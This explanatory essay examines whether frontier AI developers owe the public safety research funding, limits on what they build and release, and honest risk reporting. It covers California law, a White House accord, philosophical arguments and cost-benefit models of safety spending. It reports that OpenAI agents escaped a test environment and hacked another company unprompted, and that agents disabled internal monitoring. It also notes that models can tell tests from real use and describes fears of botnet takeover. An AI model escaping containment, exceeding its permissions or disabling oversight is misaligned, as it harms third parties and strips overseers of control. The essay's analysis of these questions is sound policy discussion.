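# AI developers' responsibility to fund safety research, accept limits and report risks honestly

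## What AI developers are being asked to do

A small number of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Their leaders warn that the technology could do great harm, but the companies keep building it. Governments, critics and some of the companies themselves argue that these developers therefore owe it to the public to fund research that makes AI safer, accept limits on what they build and release, and report the danger honestly.

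### Who the developers are

A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models, which are AI models at or near the most capable level yet reached. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The number of operations measures compute, the computing power that companies use to train, study and run models. Compute is only a stand-in for ability, but a company can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. According to AGORA's archived copy of the act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "large" frontier developer also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

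The main American developers are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Their leaders and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia signed a safety accord at the White House on 29 September 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps On Frontier Responsibilities* (2026). In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto thinks the others will struggle to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek also train strong models, but none signed. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

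### From research to release

A new model begins with research, and two kinds of research compete for the same staff and chips. Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more. Safety research aims to understand or reduce the harm they may do. It includes testing, monitoring and alignment, which means making a system reliably act as its developers and users intend. The two kinds overlap in places, since a model that follows instructions better is both safer and easier to sell.

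The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an evidence review by more than 100 experts, divides the work that follows into six stages, and a company can hold back at any of them.

| Stage | What the developer does | How it can hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Gathers and cleans text, images and other examples | Leave out dangerous knowledge |
| Pre-training | Runs the data through the model for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips | Postpone the run or make it smaller |
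| Post-training | Refines the model, alternating with tests | Stop or retrain if tests turn up a danger |
| System integration | Adds tools, filters and an interface | Withhold risky tools, block harmful requests |
| Deployment | Puts the system to use inside the company, or offers it to customers and the public | Restrict internal use, delay or refuse release |
| Monitoring | Watches how people use the system and updates it | Withdraw it |

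A company cannot withdraw a model once it has published the weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, because anyone may already have a copy. Stopping before release is also hard if the company waits until the last stages of development to ask whether it should go ahead. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and by then the company has spent most of the money.

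Two developments in 2026 count against relying on public release as the main checkpoint for AI safety. In July, before any release, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that pursue a goal by using tools such as a web browser, with little human oversight) broke out of a test environment and hacked another company. Companies also increasingly use unreleased models to build more capable successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes this process, called recursive self-improvement, as the main reason progress has been faster since the summer. He proposes pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development, and such a limit has to apply well before release. Some in the industry would still keep release as the main checkpoint. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has suggested that research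 is unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

### The harms at issue

Misuse is the harm with the most evidence, at least for cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and they report that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI. By June 2026, Amodei was citing his own company's Claude Mythos Preview, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, as proof that frontier models endanger banks and critical infrastructure. The risk from biological weapons is less certain. Models can supply expert-level laboratory instructions, but an attacker would still have to obtain materials, and Bengio and colleagues find it hard to judge how much of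 an obstacle that is.

Loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In such scenarios, the usual cause is misalignment, a model's tendency to use its abilities against human intentions. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control. The July 2026 attack gives some reason to doubt that judgement. It fell well short of the definition, since nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but the agents did attack targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one executive's forecast, but its premise that the same misbehaviour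 does more harm in a more capable system is hard to dispute.

Economic disruption is a different sort of problem because a model can put people out of work even when it behaves exactly as its developer intends. Economists disagree about how many people could lose their jobs. The early evidence in the *International AI Safety Report* showed no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for junior workers in exposed occupations such as writing.

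Proposals for limits mostly leave out job losses. SB 53 covers "catastrophic risk", which it ties to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants governments to be able to block a model over cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research. For job losses, he turns to wage insurance and income support instead. Developers therefore mainly owe information about jobs, and perhaps money.

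### Stewardship

Official texts often describe AI developers as stewards, who look after something on behalf of others and answer to them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member countries, based its AI principles on this idea. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls for "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI" and holds that those who develop or operate AI "should be accountable" for it. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) uses stronger language, stating that companies building the technology have "a profound obligation to behave responsibly".

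The idea that a steward works on someone else's behalf fits AI companies easily enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have written that the company's first commitment is to build AI "in service of humanity". The idea that a steward answers to someone is harder to apply. The owner of an estate can dismiss a bad steward, but the public did not appoint the AI companies and has no direct way to remove them. The OECD principles call for accountability without naming anyone to whom a developer must answer.

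Altman and Pachocki also want to spread the responsibility more widely. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), they compare AI to the car, which became safer through better roads and the enforcement of seat belt and traffic laws, and they argue for distributing AI's power broadly so that society can build its own defences. This is partly right, since no developer can protect every hospital's computers. But developers are still responsible for making their own products safer, just as carmakers had to fit the seat belts.

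### The three duties

Developers are asked to fund safety research with money, staff and compute. A company meets this duty when it pays people to look for problems with its own products and lets them publish what they find. OpenAI did this in autumn 2026 with a study finding that AI models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A company would break the duty if it promised its safety team a share of its chips and then gave those chips to the team building its next product. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, but outsiders cannot check that claim without a number.

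Accepting limits usually starts with a safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The core of a framework is a set of if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated step once a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. A company might set the threshold at the ability to guide a novice through making a known biological weapon, test each new model for it, and promise tighter security and a delayed release for any model that has it. In 2025 several developers roughly followed this approach, adding safeguards before release when their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make such weapons. The tests are the weak point because models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a model could cross a threshold without its developer noticing.

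In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, an AI company, alleging that OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

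Honest reporting includes publishing routine risk reports, which assess the dangers a developer's models pose and its safeguards, and disclosing incidents when they happen. OpenAI met this duty when it announced the Hugging Face attack itself on 21 July, as did Amodei when he acknowledged similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic. A developer would breach the duty if it told customers that monitoring worked while its internal records showed agents switching it off. Bonta accuses OpenAI of something close to this, calling its promises about safety deceptive. Yet part of the state's case comes from OpenAI's own disclosures, including one in October that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. A less scrupulous company might respond to such use of its disclosures by reporting less.

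A developer that reports on itself is judging its own work, so Amodei's September essay proposes embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Bank supervisors sometimes work this way. Anthropic committed to the arrangement, and OpenAI followed. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) reports that by November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

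### Moral, voluntary and legal duties

When people say AI developers "must" do something, they can mean a moral duty, a voluntary commitment or a legal duty. A moral duty holds whether or not the company agrees to it, and a company that ignores it faces blame. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that the law did not require. A legal duty is enforceable by a court or regulator. The 2023 White House text covers all three: it asserts a "profound obligation", lists promises that companies had chosen to make, and calls those promises a first step towards binding rules.

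Developers first wrote safety frameworks because they, or their critics, thought a responsible company should. In SB 53, the California legislature noted that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice "voluntarily", but that some reported too little or too inconsistently to protect the public. Since 1 January 2026, the act has required large frontier developers to publish a framework, comply with it and review it every year. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), but private citizens cannot sue over noncompliance. That maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the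 smallest company the act classes as large.

SB 53 holds developers to their published frameworks but lets them decide what those frameworks say. Each company still chooses its own thresholds, and it may rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy the act and kept another as its real policy.

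Other practices have moved less far from voluntary commitment toward law. The White House accord of September 2026 asks each company for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to make sure problems get fixed. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it carries no penalties and says only that it may "make sense to codify" the steps later. California has already adopted two laws in 2026 that set standards for independent AI auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Amodei, whose company backed disclosure laws in 2025, now wants mandatory outside testing and a government power to block releases, modeled on aircraft regulation.

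A promise can also carry legal weight without a new statute. Bonta's suit relies on California's general law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, which a safety pledge could itself violate if it misled the public. The duty to fund safety research has moved the least from promise into law. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including thresholds, cybersecurity and internal use, but not research spending.

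## Why developers might owe more than other companies

Every company has to obey the law and avoid defrauding its customers. People who hold frontier developers to a higher standard usually rely on one of four arguments, which do not all support the same duties.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Imposed risk | Developers endanger people who have not agreed to it. Nobody may do that unless special conditions hold. | Developers must meet those conditions or stop. |
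| Polluter pays | Developers take the profit while others bear much of the harm. Whoever profits from a harmful activity should pay for the harm. | Developers must pay to prevent the harm and make up for it. |
| Knowledge and access | Only developers can open their unreleased models to study and change how they build them. Whoever creates a danger and can best reduce it should do so. | Developers must investigate the danger and act on what they find. |
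| Promises | Developers have promised to build AI safely, and others have relied on that. People should keep such promises. | Developers must do what they promised. |

### Risk without consent

Conventional risk analysis approves an activity if its total benefits exceed its total risks. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects that this lets a benefit to one person make up for a danger to another. He starts instead from a prima facie right not to be exposed to danger by other people, and asks what could override it.

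Requiring everyone's permission would not work, since any one resident could then veto all driving in a town. A rule that each risk must benefit the person exposed to it would be just as strict, because a stranger's driving doesn't benefit the pedestrian it endangers. But the pedestrian may well gain from a system in which everyone is free to drive. Hansson also requires fairness, because otherwise a privileged class could leave the dangerous work to people who gained almost nothing from it. His final rule permits a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage", where "her" means the person at risk.

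A frontier developer would struggle to show that it meets this rule. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, which would benefit nearly everyone if the cures reached them. But a junior writer who loses work to AI faces the same risk of catastrophe as the company's shareholders and may get far less in return.

Critics of a right not to be put at risk object that it would forbid almost everything people do. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two solutions, ignoring risks below some threshold or permitting risks but requiring compensation, and finds serious practical problems with both. I expect the threshold problem to matter less for frontier AI than for driving, because the estimated risks are so high.

 

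Hansson reports that the usual limits for lethal risks are 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, and that proposals above 1 in 10,000 are hard to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey at top AI conferences in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. These are opinions rather than measured frequencies, and no single company accounts for all the danger. But a company responsible for a hundredth of a 10% risk would still expose everyone to a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, ten times the 1 in 10,000 level that proposed limits rarely exceed.

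This argument supports limits most directly, since a company that is wrongly endangering people should endanger them less. It also supports honest reporting, because people cannot judge whether a risk is worth taking if the company hides it. It supports research funding less strongly, because a company that spent half its budget on safety research and then released a dangerous model would still have endangered people.

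### Paying for the harm

Under the polluter-pays principle in environmental policy, whoever causes pollution should pay to prevent it and clean it up. Hansson describes a Swedish factory whose economic benefits outweigh its harm to health for the country as a whole, but whose neighbours bear all the health risk and get a small share of the money. AI has a similar pattern. Amodei expects it to earn "literally trillions of dollars per year", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, and the harm can fall on outsiders, as it did on Hugging Face in July 2026.

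The principle most clearly supports funding safety research, which is a cost of preventing harm. It also supports compensation. Endörfer argues that banning highly beneficial activities because they are risky would sacrifice too much, and that requiring compensation for the harm they cause is likely to be an important part of any compromise.

On its own, the principle does not support limits, because a factory that pays for its pollution may go on polluting. It also fails for the worst harms, because the dead cannot receive compensation and few companies could pay for the damage from a botnet attack on the scale that Amodei fears. Developers' customers also profit, and could share the cost through higher prices or taxes. Amodei thinks that wealthy individuals have an obligation to help, but that duty would rest on their ability to pay rather than on having caused the problem.

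### Knowledge and access

The philosopher Hans Jonas (1972), in *Technology and Responsibility*, argued that older ethics dealt with actions whose effects were nearby and immediate. Under it, nobody blamed a well-meaning person for consequences that appeared generations later. Modern technology has effects that are vast, cumulative and often irreversible, so Jonas calls knowledge of them "a prime duty". He expects people to fall short of this duty, because their ability to build things grows faster than their ability to predict the effects. Someone who cannot foresee the results therefore has a reason for restraint and cannot use ignorance as an excuse.

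In his later book, Jonas holds that people's care for other living beings should match their power over them (discussed in *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, Claremont Review of Books). His model is the parent, whose duty to a child does not depend on a contract or on getting anything in return.

Frontier developers fit this description well. They have "the greatest expertise" on their own models, as Amodei put it in the essay Axios reported, and they can observe a model months before anyone else knows it exists. The argument therefore supports safety research and honest reporting. It also supports limits when a developer cannot tell what its next model will be able to do.

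Only the developer can give outside researchers access, but this does not settle who should pay for safety research. A government could fund all of it as long as the company cooperated. Academics and embedded evaluators can do much of the work once they have access, so the claim that developers alone can reduce the danger also goes too far.

### Promises

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes several companies' statements of purpose. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it was worried about late-stage development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Anthropic described itself as dedicated to "generating research about the opportunities and risks of AI". Google DeepMind says it is working to ensure that AI "benefits everyone".

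A promise matters most when other people act on it, and Amodei offers some evidence that they do. He writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. They turned down other jobs partly because of what Anthropic said about itself.

The argument supports only the duties a company has promised to meet. Anthropic's statement commits it to research on risk, but not to any particular amount. Google DeepMind's statement commits it to very little that an outsider could check. A developer that promised nothing would owe nothing under this argument, which gives companies a reason to avoid making promises. The other three arguments apply whether or not a company has made a promise.

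### Stewards and shareholders

The word "steward" has too narrow a meaning in management theory to supply a fifth argument. Agency theory treats managers as self-interested, so owners need controls over them. Donaldson and Davis, in *Stewardship Theory or Agency Theory*, tested this by examining whether shareholders do better when one person is both chair of the board and chief executive. They found no support for agency theory and some support for the rival view that managers can be trustworthy stewards. Davis, Schoorman and Donaldson (1997), in *Toward a Stewardship Theory of Management*, tried to reconcile the two theories by proposing that the outcome depends on the manager's psychology and the organisation's situation. Hernandez (2007) widened the idea to leaders who put the long-term interests of shareholders and other stakeholders ahead of their own.

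None of this shows that AI developers owe the public anything. The early theory was about serving shareholders, and it favoured fewer checks on the chief executive, while critics of AI companies want more of them. The 1997 model is more useful here. If a leader's situation matters as well as their character, a sincere chief executive facing fierce commercial competition may still fail to act as a steward.

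The economist Milton Friedman (1970), in *A Friedman doctrine*, denies that executives have any social responsibility of this kind. He argues that an executive works for the owners, who generally want as much money as possible "while conforming to the basic rules of the society". In his view, executives who spend company money on a social cause are taking it from shareholders, customers or employees. He compares this to levying a tax and deciding how to spend it, which he considers a job for elected governments, and he doubts that an executive would know how to spend it well. He also rejects the reply that some problems are too urgent to wait for legislation, arguing that people who say this have failed to persuade a majority and want to get their way undemocratically.

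Friedman's conditions are more compatible with the three duties than his reputation suggests. As Elrick and Thies point out, the famous slogan that business's responsibility is to increase its profits simplifies a longer sentence, which requires competition "without deception or fraud". A company that misled the public about its risks would therefore break Friedman's rules too. Those rules include "ethical custom" as well as the law. He also accepts that owners may set up a corporation for a purpose other than profit, such as running a hospital. Investors in Anthropic bought into a public benefit corporation, though how far the law lets its directors sacrifice returns is a separate question. Nor does Friedman object to safety spending that pays for itself in the long run.

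Friedman's objection still applies to safety research that neither the law nor the owners require. He argued that executives should not cut pollution by more than the law requires and the company's interests justify, and he would probably have treated AI safety the same way. But he defends the market on the ground that all cooperation in it is voluntary, and the people an AI company endangers have not agreed to the risk. Shareholders have no right to profits made by endangering strangers, so a company that holds back a dangerous model is not giving their money to charity.

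### Whether someone worse would take over

Some developers defend their work by arguing that others would do it without them. Musk has indicated that he takes part in the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) because he believes it would happen without him, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Amodei told CNN in September 2026 that if the industry goes too slowly, "the wrong people will be in charge of the technology", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?*. By "the wrong people" he largely means authoritarian states.

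Joe Carlsmith, who left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, made a more careful version of the case. He imagined the AI industry with and without Anthropic and felt worse about the version without it. Frontier companies can do some useful things better than others can, such as sharing credible evidence of danger, and he thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do them. He weighed this against the company's part in speeding up the race and concluded that Anthropic was probably doing more good than harm, though he was less sure than he would have liked.

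Every developer can make this argument, but they cannot all be better than whoever would replace them. A company that joins the race also changes it. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead "accelerates the field", so a developer has to weigh the harm it prevents against the acceleration it causes. The people making that comparison often have money at stake. One reader of Carlsmith's post, *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, asked why he was comfortable taking shares in a company whose models his work might show to be unsafe. Carlsmith had already acknowledged "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives".

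A company can behave better than its competitors and still behave unacceptably. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* (2026), he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". According to Amodei, Coxon also called Anthropic the most responsible of the developers.

Even where the replacement argument succeeds, it only excuses a company that behaves better than the rival it claims to be keeping out, by spending more on safety or accepting stricter limits. The same applies to Amodei's "race to the top", in which a careful company sets an example that others follow. The replacement argument also gives developers a reason to support a general slowdown, since it rests on the fear that others will carry on. A leader who says "we would stop if everyone did" should help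 bring that about, even though an agreement among rivals might look like a cartel.

### Whether private leaders have the authority

A developer that accepts strict limits draws a different complaint, that its unelected chief executive is deciding which dangers the public will face and which cures it will wait for. Friedman thought that socially minded executives were trying to be "simultaneously legislator, executive and jurist". Amodei shares some of this concern. In January 2026 he named AI companies as a source of risk, because they control large data centres and could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. In September he and Altman urged world leaders to work together on governing AI, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards* (Compton and Lachter, 2026).

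The complaint is much stronger against releasing a dangerous model than against withholding one. A drug company usurps the regulator's job if it sells a pill without approval on its own judgement, but not if it shelves the pill because it might be unsafe. Likewise, an AI company needs no mandate to refrain from endangering people, but it has no authority to decide for everyone that a risk is small enough. Withholding a model can still be an abuse of power if the company keeps using it privately or gives access only to favoured customers.

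The lack of a mandate is a good argument for legislation, and for honest reporting in the meantime, since legislators cannot set limits on dangers they do not know about. It does little to justify doing nothing until a law passes, because a company that waits for rules is still making a decision about safety, even when the government does not want to make those rules. President Trump responded to the calls for a slowdown by writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to The New Indian Express' *Why tech leaders call for slower AI development worldwide*.

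Jonas saw a gap in democratic authority too. Elected governments answer to people who are alive now, and "the unborn are powerless". But this does not entitle executives to decide instead, because future generations cannot vote out a chief executive who claims to act for them either. Jonas addressed his principle to public policy rather than private conduct, and critics have still accused him of authoritarianism. *Hans Jonas's Noble ‘Heuristics of Fear'* defends him against that charge.

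### Whether building can be justified at all

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI could make biological attacks easier, with a serious risk of casualties "potentially in the millions or more". Altman has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Both have continued to build AI while funding research to make it safer.

The case for stopping begins with the size of the stakes. Jonas held that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity as a whole, however good the odds. Hansson helps explain why this differs from ordinary gambles. If compulsory seat belts are expected to cut a region's road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 more people a year will survive, because accidents are common enough for chance variations to average out. This reasoning fails for a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war, since there may be nobody left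 to benefit from the better average. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) therefore holds that those who want to build artificial general intelligence bear the burden of proving that the risks are manageable. Funding research does not meet that burden until the research succeeds. A drug company that suspects its pill could kill thousands of people may not sell it just because it is also paying for a study of the side effects.

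The case for building AI carefully starts from the fact that other companies will probably keep building it. Amodei argues that the danger depends on who builds AI and how. Suppose the chance of human extinction is 10% if a careful developer stays out and 8% if it takes part. With about 8 billion people alive, taking part would then prevent 160 million deaths on average. Carefully built systems might also defend people against carelessly built ones. Delay can also lead to deaths. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

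Those percentages are invented, and real ones would be very hard to estimate. If the careful developer's presence made its rivals hurry, the risk might rise to 12%, and the same arithmetic would count against the developer. Lowering the total risk is also not the only thing that matters morally. Hansson imagines a gas leak that a factory can fix by sending in a repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or by venting the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths and venting means 10, yet Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to him and infringe his rights. Similarly, a developer might make the world safer overall and still wrong the people its models harmed.

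Funding safety research is not enough on either view. If the technology is likely to kill millions however carefully anyone builds it, a developer should stop, no matter how much research it funds. If careful building can make it safe, the developer may have a good reason to continue, but only if it takes that care, which includes delaying or abandoning a model when the research goes badly. Carlsmith thinks a safety researcher may rightly work even for a company that does more harm than good, provided the researcher's own work helps. A chief executive cannot use that defence, because they decide whether the company builds the model.

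A leader who takes the second view also has to be able to stop. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that every developer state publicly who can halt training or deployment, what would trigger that decision, and whether it would hold if competitors continued. It compares this to a rocket launch, where a "no-go" from any station is enough to stop the launch. Amodei's assurance that Anthropic would stop is much more reliable if someone else at the company or outside it has the power to halt the work.

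## How much safety research developers should fund, and how much they do

In October 2023, a week before an international summit on AI safety in Britain, a group of researchers wrote in a paper that companies and governments should spend at least a third of their AI research and development (R&D) funding on safety and ethical use. The group included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. According to Insurance Journal, three of its members had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and one was a Nobel laureate. *Science* published the paper in 2024.

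### A third of the budget

A company that followed the proposal would spend at least one dollar on safety and ethical use for every two dollars it spent on other AI research. Bengio's main argument was that AI was progressing much faster than the precautions against it, so the money had to move quickly too. Under the proposal, governments would also make companies legally liable for harm that they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. This liability would give companies a financial reason to fund research on preventing disasters.

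Some companies responded to such calls by warning of high compliance costs and disproportionate liability. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called complaints like these ridiculous and said sandwich shops face more regulations than AI companies. He had a point about regulation in 2023, but setting a fixed share for safety research also has problems.

The share of its budget that a company spends on safety research measures effort, but outsiders can't use it to judge results. One company could spend a third of its budget and learn nothing useful, while another spends a tenth and learns how to detect when a model is lying.

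Safety research also needs a different mix of resources. It usually takes less compute than training a large frontier model, as Anthropic pointed out when it released its own figures (Infobae, *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo*, 2026), and some of it relies more on human expertise than on chips. If a company gave safety a tenth of its compute and a third of its best researchers, it would be hard to say whether it had met the target.

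The right share also depends on how dangerous a company's work is. A company whose models are weaker than those anyone can already download has less to investigate than one about to hand its research over to AI agents.

The main argument for a fixed share is that it helps a company resist cutting safety research. A company that sets the budget afresh every quarter can find a reason to cut it whenever a rival releases a better product. A minimum is harder to argue with, and outsiders can check it if the company publishes its figures. The 2023 proposal was for "at least" a third, so a company facing unusual danger could still spend more. But a minimum is only useful if it is near the right level, and a third, being a round number, may be only a rough guess.

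### Spending until the last dollar pays

Economists would apply the general rule that a developer should keep spending on safety until the last dollar buys a reduction in risk worth exactly one dollar. Each additional dollar usually buys less than the one before, because researchers can start with their most promising ideas.

Applying the rule requires putting a dollar value on a life. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) uses about $10 million, a standard figure in American safety policy. The figure reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. Someone who would pay $10,000 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying values their life at $10 million in this sense.

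Suppose a developer can buy safety research in blocks of $100 million and fears a disaster that would kill 1 million people. The numbers below are invented.

| Spending | Cut in the chance of disaster | Deaths prevented on average | Value to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | $1 billion |
| Next $100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | $100 million |
| Next $100 million | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | $10 million |

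The developer should stop at $200 million. Another $100 million would save one life on average, and the same money could save more people elsewhere.

The answer changes if the developer counts only its own losses. Suppose the disaster would wipe out a company worth $500 billion. Cutting its chance by 1 in 10,000 is worth $50 million to the shareholders, half of what the research costs. They would not fund even the first block, although it is worth $1 billion to the public. So a company that spends what is best for its owners will spend too little, even if its managers estimate the danger perfectly.

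### What removing a 1% risk is worth

Jones applied the same reasoning to the danger that AI kills everyone. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. This is more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000. If the danger will arrive within the next 10 to 20 years, spending 5–10% of income every year to remove it could be worthwhile.

Jones points out that Americans made a sacrifice on this scale during the Covid-19 pandemic, when they gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He accepts that the comparison has many limits and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

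Research will not remove the whole risk, so the calculation also needs a measure of how well the spending works. In Jones's model, the best level of spending satisfies this equation:

safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones measures the value of a life in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. If effectiveness is only 0.01 and the risk is 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%. Even on these cautious figures, the United States should spend almost 2% of its GDP on reducing the risk.

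The full model accounts for how effectiveness changes as spending grows. In the baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. Research can remove at most half that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers.

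| Assumption changed | Best yearly spending (share of GDP) |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Research can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count, in a number equal to today's population | 29.5% |

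Spending on safety research falls when the research works badly, because the money achieves little, and also when it works very well, because a smaller sum is enough.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs and almost always zero in the rest. The best share is zero when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety, which happens when the risk is low and research can do little about it. For example, if research could remove only a tenth of the baseline risk instead of half, the best policy would be to spend nothing.

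These results do not depend on caring about the distant future, since the baseline gives no weight to people not yet alive. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes in general.

Jones's argument is weakest on how effective the spending would be. Nobody has measured how much a trillion dollars of safety research would reduce the risk of extinction, and his figure of one half is a guess. He told Stanford's business school that he could not say exactly what the right number was, according to Gilson (2026). The 1% risk is also a guess, though probably not an alarmist one, since Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimates were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. When he let the risk range up to 10%, average spending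 rose to 20.7% of GDP.

The model also describes a whole country, so it can't be used to work out what any one company owes. One percent of American GDP is roughly $290 billion. Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Our latest work*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. No developer could pay $290 billion alone, and there may not be enough qualified researchers to spend it well. Jones thinks that AI companies impose huge costs on outsiders, and he ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. For developers, his model supports the more modest conclusion that they should do more safety research unless the danger is very small or the research is nearly useless, because their combined effort is far below 1% of GDP.

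### Where the compute should come from

A company that wants to do more safety research has to take the compute from something else. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether it should come from serving customers or from capability research. Gan models a single developer that starts with 50% of its compute going to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers.

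The model covers an 18-month period that begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts. Danger builds up in two ways. It grows with every month that a powerful AI system is in use, because the system has more chances to do harm, and it grows with each gain in ability, however fast the company makes it. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. A regulator wants the lowest chance of catastrophe, but it limits how much service customers can lose, and it won't delay any advance by more than 12 months in case a rival gets ahead.

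Taking the chips from customers reduces their service during the 18 months but doesn't delay any advances. If the chips come from capability research instead, the advances arrive later, which gives safety researchers more time to prepare for each one but also exposes people to existing models for longer. On balance the delay helps, and in Gan's baseline a unit of compute taken from capability research removes 25% more danger than one taken from customers.

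The delay also hurts customers, who must wait longer for better models. They may be waiting for chips as well, because the company will no longer need capability research at the end of the period and can put the research hardware to other uses. Which source is cheaper depends on whether customers can use that hardware.

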